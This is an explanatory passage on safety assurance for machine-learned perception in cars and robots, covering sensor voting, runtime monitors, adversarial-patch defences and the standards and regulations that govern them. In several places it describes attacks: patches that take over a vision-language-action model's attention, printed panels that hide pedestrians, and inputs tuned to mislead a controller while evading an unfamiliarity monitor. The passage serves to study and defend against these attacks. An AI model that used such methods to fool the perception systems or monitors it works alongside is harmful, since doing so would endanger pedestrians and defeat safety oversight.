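Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separate perception systems that use different technologies and vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Let p be the probability that one system misses a danger in an hour of driving, and let c measure how much more often two systems fail together than they would if they were independent. The vote misses a danger only if at least two systems miss it. There are three pairs, so the probability is at most 3cp². With the same limit for false dangers ("ghosts"), the total is

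probability of a dangerous error ≤ 6cp²

If p is 10⁻⁵ and c is 1, this gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets their target of 10⁻⁹. They conclude that tests on the order of 100,000 hours would be enough, instead of a billion.

The saving depends almost entirely on c, which those tests cannot establish. By the rule of three, about 300,000 hours without an error would support a p of 10⁻⁵ for each system. But 300,000 hours without a joint error are also compatible with a joint error rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which would mean that the systems always fail together and the vote misses dangers at 10,000 times the target rate.

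The argument for a small c is that different sensors fail for different physical reasons. Radar works in bad weather but metal objects can confuse it, while cameras have roughly the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it makes cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that aren't there. These differences are a good reason to expect fewer shared errors in bad weather. They are a weaker reason to expect fewer shared errors about a person pushing a loaded bicycle if the developers trained the camera and lidar detectors on the same streets. They also don't stop an attacker from designing an object that fools both, as researchers did with the altered traffic cones.

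### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Another kind of monitor is meant to detect images that a learned controller's training did not prepare it for. It scores how unfamiliar each image is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest version flags images on which the network's confidence is low. Others compare the network's internal activations with those recorded during training, or run several differently trained networks and measure how much their outputs differ.

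A car that processes 10 images a second processes 36,000 an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images would therefore produce 1,800 false alarms an hour, although a 5% rate may look good in a benchmark. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.003% to limit false alarms to one an hour.

Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur about once in 90 hours. But false alarms tend to repeat from one image to the next, just as missed detections do. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, runs of five or more occur about 56 times an hour. Waiting for five images also takes about half a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres.

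If the car had to stop at every alarm, even one false alarm an hour from a detector of unfamiliar scenes would be too many. If a dangerous unfamiliar scene occurs once in 1,000 hours, that rate would mean 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Many unfamiliar scenes are harmless, such as a strangely painted house, and some dangerous errors happen in scenes that look ordinary. Yang and Wang add that these detectors depend on the particular model and dataset and give no firm guarantees. An attacker who knows the detector can also search for a pattern that misleads the controller while keeping the unfamiliarity score low.

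### A monitor that checks for consistency

Yang and Wang's monitor, FAME (October 2025), checks whether the output of a pedestrian detector is consistent over time. Their rule requires that any object classified as a pedestrian up to 30 metres ahead be detected with more than 0.8 confidence in at least 90% of images. They wrote the rule in a formal language and generated the monitor's code from it automatically. The monitor needs less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

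In tests in the CARLA simulator with YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, the monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 difficult scenarios, with conditions such as fog and glare, it caught 29 of the detector's 31 failures. In one case, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 images in a row, and the monitor detected that a person it had been tracking had disappeared.

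At 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be as low as 79%, and the false-alarm rate as high as 3.6% per scenario. If a scenario lasts a minute, that would allow about two false alarms an hour. More importantly, Yang and Wang used the monitor's own rule to count failures. The 93.5% detection rate therefore shows that the monitor applies its rule well, but gives little evidence of how many dangerous errors the rule covers.

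In the two missed cases, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule does not cover. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that no real pedestrian may be labelled a statue. A simulator can check this because it has the real pedestrians' positions, but a car on the road cannot. Without those positions, the monitor relies on inconsistencies, so it would not help the person with the shopping bags if the detector missed that person in every image.

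The test did not include an attacker. A printed panel that made the detector lose a pedestrian occasionally might set off the monitor, but one that hid the person from the start would not. The results are also counts of alarms, not of avoided collisions. In one difficult scenario, the monitor raised an alarm when a mailbox briefly hid part of a pedestrian on the pavement. The alarm was correct under the rule, but a car that braked hard at every such alarm would be unpleasant and possibly dangerous.

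### Training a robot to resist patches

Developers can also try to make the learned controller itself harder to deceive, for example by adversarial training on manipulated images. In August 2026, Zhang, Yin and colleagues published SARF, a more targeted method for vision-language-action models, in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*. They found that a patch can take over the model's *attention*, the weights that set how much each part of an image contributes to the next movement. SARF retrains only the part of the model that processes images. It shows one copy of the model a clean image and a second copy a manipulated one, and trains the second copy to give the gripper and the objects the same attention as the first copy does.

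The researchers tested SARF on OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator, with patches covering 5% of the image. The table shows average failure rates over four groups of tasks. EDPA is an earlier attack, and AGSD is the researchers' own attack, designed to capture the model's attention.

| Version of OpenVLA | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch | AGSD patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.2% | 49.5% | 100% | 100% |
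| With adversarial training | 26.8% | 27.2% | 65.8% | 96.6% |
| With SARF | 23.5% | 24.6% | 27.4% | 28.6% |

The adversarially trained version used a defence published with EDPA. The defence helped against EDPA patches but hardly at all against AGSD. Both forms of training removed nearly all the harm from random patches, so they also help with a functional insufficiency that involves no attacker.

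For SARF, the researchers computed new AGSD patches against the retrained model. This is stronger evidence than a test with old patches would be, because defences often work only until an attacker takes them into account. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine recently published defences and defeated six completely and one partly. But the new patches were still designed to capture the model's attention, which SARF trains the model to resist. Another attacker could choose a different aim, or put the patch under an object the robot has to handle. Zhang and colleagues leave attacks by other researchers to future work.

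They also tried three tasks on a real arm, with 100 attempts per task and condition. The original model succeeded in 72% of attempts without a patch and 23% with a printed one. SARF raised the success rate with the patch to 65%. The improvement is much too large to be due to chance, but all versions faced the same printed patch, so the experiment did not test an attacker who adapts. As in the earlier patch studies, the results measure completed tasks, not dangerous movements.

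*Certified robustness* replaces such tests with a proof. Zhang and colleagues mention PatchGuard, which makes each internal feature of an image classifier depend on only a small part of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few features. In a simplified version, 100 small regions of an image each vote for "person" or "background", and a patch of the permitted size can change at most nine votes. Each changed vote reduces the lead by two, so if "person" leads by more than 18, no such patch can reverse the result. The proof doesn't cover larger patches or images with a smaller lead, and it guarantees only that a patch won't change the answer, which doesn't help if the classifier was already wrong.

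### Which countermeasure helps with what

| Countermeasure | Malfunction | Distributional shift | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical redundant computers | Very effective against random hardware faults, but not shared programming errors | No help, because all copies make the same mistake | No help, for the same reason |
| Different types of sensor | The system can survive the loss of one | Helps where the sensors have different weaknesses | The attacker may have to fool several sensors at once |
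| Adversarial training | No help with a failed part | Some help with changes resembling the training examples | Helps against similar attacks, uncertain against new ones |
| Certified robustness | No help with a failed part | Covers only the type of change in the proof | A guarantee, but only up to a set patch size and for some images |
| Narrowing the ODD | Lower speeds give the backup more time | Helps if somebody can predict where the difficult conditions will occur | Helps in a locked factory, much less on a public road |
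| Remote assistance | Helps after the machine has reached a safe state | Helps if the machine asks and the person answers correctly | Helps with visible tricks such as traffic cones, if the machine asks |

Only using different types of sensor helps substantially in all three columns, and even then the benefit depends on how many weaknesses the sensors share. Waymo's flood restrictions show how narrowing the ODD can fail in practice, and the mistaken answer about a school bus shows how remote assistance can fail.

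Remote assistance also depends on having few alarms. If each answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant can handle at most 120 questions an hour. A car that sent all 1,800 false alarms from the earlier example would need 15 assistants. A car at 20 m/s also travels 600 metres in 30 seconds, so in an emergency it must first reach a safe state by itself.

### The cost of stopping

A checker that stops the car whenever safety is in doubt will miss few dangers, but the stops can cause accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn about braking hard at high speed for an object that isn't there when another car is behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the driver behind takes one second to react. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a relative speed of about 8 m/s (29 km/h). If the front car brakes at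 only 4 m/s², the driver behind can easily avoid a collision. But the front car then needs 50 metres to stop instead of 25, which could be too far if the danger is real.

The earlier example of unintended braking assumed one injury in every 500 cases. Suppose a monitor prevents one injury in every 10,000 hours of driving. It then prevents more injuries than it causes only if it makes fewer than 500 false stops in that time, or one every 20 hours. If the car brakes for every false alarm, a detector with 1,800 false alarms an hour causes 36,000 times as many false stops as this limit allows.

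Even after a gentle stop, a stationary car can block an ambulance or cause a rear-end collision. Yang and Wang describe responses that keep the car moving, in which it slows down and leaves more distance, or hands control to a simpler controller. These are usually better than stopping in a traffic lane, but the simpler controller still needs the positions of the lane and the other vehicles. If these come from the same failed camera or deceived detector, it can't drive safely either.

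A stricter monitor also makes it easier for people to stop the car on purpose, as activists did with traffic cones. Someone who triggers a false alarm from the roadside could cause a crash on a fast road.

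## What standards and regulators require as proof

The maker of a steering computer can show an assessor a calculated failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour and a list of the faults that the computer's safety mechanisms catch. Nobody has equivalent evidence for a pedestrian detector, so standards committees have largely given up on fixed requirements for learned components. They instead ask the maker to argue that its evidence is sufficient. How much such an argument proves depends on who can reject it, and laws on who can do so differ widely between countries.

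### IEC 61508 and its advice against AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, lists "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" in a table of software techniques and marks it NR, "not recommended", for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers may still use a technique marked NR if they justify it, according to *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text by Lundteigen. People often call the entry a ban, and the same text also says that the standard "does not permit" AI.

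The entry also covers less than its reputation suggests. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it concerns only AI that corrects faults in a control system, which would make the system's reaction to a fault unpredictable. It doesn't cover a learned controller that does the system's ordinary work. They are right about the wording, but this doesn't help a developer much, because the reasons behind the advice apply more widely. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists these reasons, which include the need for correctness against a specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictability and a testable design. A pedestrian detector has trouble meeting nearly all of these needs, whether or not it corrects faults.

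Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose fitting learned models into the old system by having assessors treat a model's errors as random failures and give them part of the permitted failure rate. Their example is a program that sorts objects into two groups by a single measured value. Suppose the values average 0 in one group and 10 in the other, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the program separates the groups at 5. It then misclassifies about one object in 3.5 million. If the second group's average drifts to 9 after the product goes on sale, the program misclassifies about one object in 32,000 from that group, about 110 times the original rate.

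The budget therefore holds only while the surroundings resemble those in training, as Braband and Schäbe themselves state. They also consider proving a model by use alone. This would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and they conclude that few makers could collect that many hours.

### Sorting AI by its role and technology

In January 2024, the international standards bodies published a technical report, TR 5469, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) notes that mature functional-safety standards either do not treat AI or forbid it. The report sorts each use of AI in two ways. The *usage level* describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function:

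| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A detector that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that helps diagnose worn brakes |
| B1, B2 | A tool for developing the safety system | A program that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A vision-language-action model moving an arm behind a light curtain |
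| D | Outside the safety function and kept separate from it | A voice assistant that plays music |

The *technology class* describes how well existing standards fit. Developers can assess Class I technology with those standards. For Class II, the standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify the properties the system needs and methods to achieve them. For Class III, developers cannot yet identify such properties and methods.

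A simple formula fitted to data may well belong in Class I. A pedestrian detector belongs in Class II at best, and a large model that follows spoken instructions is harder to classify. The scheme is most useful for the robot arm behind the light curtain. Its model may be in Class III, but at level C the safety of the people nearby depends on the curtain and the brakes, which engineers can assess in the usual way.

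For technology outside Class I, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: collecting data, training the model, and running it. Developers choose the properties that matter at each stage and set acceptance criteria for them. ISO/IEC also warns about models that continue to learn in use, because their behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the two car standards

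ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is the car industry's own document on AI, published by ISO in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement than a full standard. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover the system's functional insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as a learned engine controller that does not need to perceive the road.

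The document proposes a causal model of how insufficiencies arise. In the running example, the causal chain would start with a training set that lacks loaded bicycles and end with the car driving on. Engineers use the chain to choose where to intervene, with options such as adding training images, setting a requirement for partly hidden people, or adding a sensor that does not depend on the trained model.

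*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows which parts of a real product ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 cover, using a neural network that estimates how full a car battery is. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still applies to the complete vehicle function and to every part that is not an AI model, such as a conventional program that prepares the sensor data. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A conventional monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. The researchers also put fault injection to a new use by disturbing the network's sensor inputs to see how it fails.

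The battery is a favourable case because the monitor can measure voltage and temperature directly, and engineers know the safe limits. A monitor for a pedestrian detector has no such quantity to measure. Skoglund and colleagues add that if the monitor cannot intervene in every kind of failure, the learned component must still meet part of the safety requirement, and someone has to show that it does.

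Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project has to build its own *assurance argument* that the risk from its AI is acceptably low. ISO explains that the document does not set detailed requirements to ensure this because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly.

### An assurance argument in miniature

An assurance argument links a claim about safety to the evidence for it and states the assumptions in between. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, use a version called Assurance 2.0, which also records doubts, or *defeaters*. The maker has to answer each doubt or openly accept the risk that remains. For a pedestrian detector, one branch of an argument might look like this:

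| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within the operational design domain (ODD), the detector misses a pedestrian in the car's path in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Evidence | No misses in 3,000 recorded encounters |
| Reasoning | By the rule of three, this supports the claim with 95% confidence |
| Assumption | The recordings are independent and resemble the encounters the car will have |
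| Doubt | No recording shows a person pushing a loaded bicycle |

Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000 pushes a loaded bicycle and the detector misses all of them. A sample of 3,000 encounters has a 22% chance of containing none of these pedestrians, so a test of that size could well miss the flaw. If the detector makes no other mistakes, it misses one pedestrian in 2,000 overall, and the claim is true even though the detector never recognises anyone pushing a loaded bicycle.

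The maker could answer by adding a claim about people with bicycles and recording 300 of them. If the detector misses none, its miss rate for this group is below 1% with the same confidence. The maker could instead add a radar and argue that it detects the bicycle's metal frame, but that claim would need its own evidence. Writing down the doubt gives an assessor a specific question to ask, though it does not make the car safer.

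A separate branch would cover the computer, with the failure rates and diagnostic coverage that ISO 26262 asks for. Both branches support the claim about the whole car, but with very different evidence. The example argument in ISO's August 2024 draft of the AI document also has points where the maker must justify confidence in an assumption, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence. In the miniature argument, the weakest point is the assumption that the recordings resemble future traffic.

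The safety argument also has to be updated when the vehicle changes. The published document calls for periodic re-evaluation, data from vehicles in use, and renewed validation and approval after retraining. Software changes can introduce new problems. Waymo, for example, traced its vehicles' trouble with school buses partly to a software release.

### Standards for the complete vehicle

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies this approach to whole autonomous vehicles. It contains long lists of topics that a safety case must address, so a maker cannot simply omit maintenance or unusual road users. Braband and Schäbe, who examined a draft, note that it covers what a safety case should argue but not how. The standard's preface states that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle".

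ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is a technical specification for automated driving systems. Chen and colleagues describe it as an overarching framework for cars that no longer rely on the driver as the fallback, building on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (the SOTIF standard). One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

For industry in general, a three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will continue the work of TR 5469. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part as requirements to use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The second part gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The third contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue entry for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.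 To complete the first part, experts from the AI and functional-safety committees will have to agree on requirements, whereas the car industry settled for principles.

ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision on 14 October 2025 and has approved work on a new edition, which is still at an early stage. For some years, makers will therefore have to base their safety arguments on a mix of finished standards, interim specifications and drafts.

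### Where the documents put deception

The printed panel that hides a person from the detector gets uneven treatment:

| Document | Treatment of deliberate deception |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No separate clause on attacks |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | A clause on adversarial and malicious inputs as a risk factor |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | General considerations on how security threats affect safety |
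| UL 4600 | The safety case has to address security, but the methods come from other standards |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Considers cybersecurity where it affects safety |

TR 5469, the most general of these documents, addresses attacks on models most directly, and the two that car engineers would use for a detector's everyday errors address them least directly. A car maker's safety team can therefore leave the testing of attacks that use printed patterns to the security team, which may not test them either if it thinks of attacks as intrusions into the car's network.

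An assurance argument can close this gap more easily than a failure-rate calculation, because it can address a doubt such as "somebody may compute a pattern that hides a pedestrian". A report from a skilled team that spent months trying to fool the detector without success would be some evidence against this doubt, whereas another 3,000 ordinary encounters would be irrelevant. The report would still be weaker than a proof, since another team might succeed.

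### Whether makers grade their own evidence

The industry has a strong technical case for flexible arguments. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that the usual procedure, in which engineers determine an integrity level and look up the measures for it, can hardly work for machine learning. Code coverage, for example, reveals little about a neural network that processes images. A battery estimator and a pedestrian detector also need such different evidence that a single list of measures would be either vague or wrong for one of them.

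Chen and colleagues add that prescriptive standards can produce extensive paperwork that adapts poorly to new systems, and that end-to-end driving networks lack validated standards. One of them works for Wayve, which develops such networks and would benefit from flexible rules, but the point may still hold. A regulator who wrote detailed rules for driving software in 2018 would probably have written them for separate detectors, trackers and planners, which some current systems don't have.

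Critics worry less about the form of the argument than about the maker writing it, because the maker chooses the claim, the test set, the confidence level and which doubts to answer. In the miniature argument, lowering the confidence from 95% to 67% reduces the number of encounters needed from 3,000 to about 1,100. If the detector misses somebody in heavy rain, the maker can declare heavy rain outside the ODD and remove the recording. That is misleading unless the car is also prevented from driving itself in heavy rain.

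Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She proposed that analysts try to show that it is unsafe instead. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) gives an example involving a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case had assumed that the type was safe because it had been in service for decades, and they left many hazards unresolved.

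Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made, that the common notations organise reasoning without validating it, and that confirmation bias remains a problem for Assurance 2.0. Their remedy is a template that divides each phase of development into people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This should stop a team from forgetting maintenance staff or test equipment, but it is less likely to make them think of an unusual case such as shopping bags on a bicycle.

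The critics' objection is a good reason to let outsiders choose some of the tests, to set the acceptance criteria before the results are known, and to give assessors the recordings of failed tests as well as successful ones. An independent assessor who sees only the finished argument can check its logic but can't tell what the maker left out. The objection doesn't justify relying on fixed rules instead, because nobody has written rules that would guarantee a safe detector.

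### Who checks the argument before sale

In Europe and Japan, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Many of the technical rules come from WP.29, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles backed a draft regulation on automated driving systems. The forum was scheduled to vote on the draft in June, and the regulation was planned to take effect in January 2027. Under the draft, the maker submits a safety case and the authority audits the maker's safety management. Track tests, road tests and reports from vehicles in service supplement the documents.

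This arrangement partly addresses the critics' concerns. The maker still writes the safety argument, but an authority can reject it and test the car. The authority needs staff who can judge a training set, and those people could usually earn more at a car company. A separate UN regulation on cybersecurity, No. 155, covers attacks, so a printed pattern meant to fool the car can be left out of both approvals, just as it can be left out of both standards.

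For robots and other machines, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the older directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can generally assess most of their own products, but under the new regulation an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. The regulation also limits self-evolving machines to their defined task and movement space, and requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. This last requirement seems broad enough to cover a printed patch designed to fool a machine's vision system.

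The outside body is involved only if the learned component performs a safety function. It would examine a network that replaces the laser scanner around a robot, but not a vision-language-action model controlling an arm that a conventional scanner can stop. This limit is sensible, and it rewards makers who keep the stopping system separate from the learned component. The word "self-evolving" is less clear. A maker could argue that a network trained by machine learning is not self-evolving if its weights are fixed when it leaves the factory. On that reading, the outside body would examine the few networks that keep learning in use but miss many of those that most need an outside check.

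The EU's AI Act addresses deception most explicitly. Its 2024 text requires high-risk systems to resist, where appropriate, inputs designed to make a model err. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cars were never directly subject to most of these duties, because the Act leaves them to vehicle-approval law. Machinery was subject to them under the 2024 text, and the Act's overlap with the Machinery Regulation was among the points that lawmakers renegotiated.

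US federal rules do not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall afterwards. In January 2025 the agency proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for automated vehicles with a role for independent assessors. Companies that chose not to join would not have had to show anyone their safety case.

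Federal standards contain tests whose results don't depend on the maker's own judgment. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking describes track tests at set speeds, by day and at night, with dummies that represent pedestrians standing, walking or running, but not pushing a bicycle. Anyone with a track can repeat these tests, while outsiders can't check most safety cases this way.
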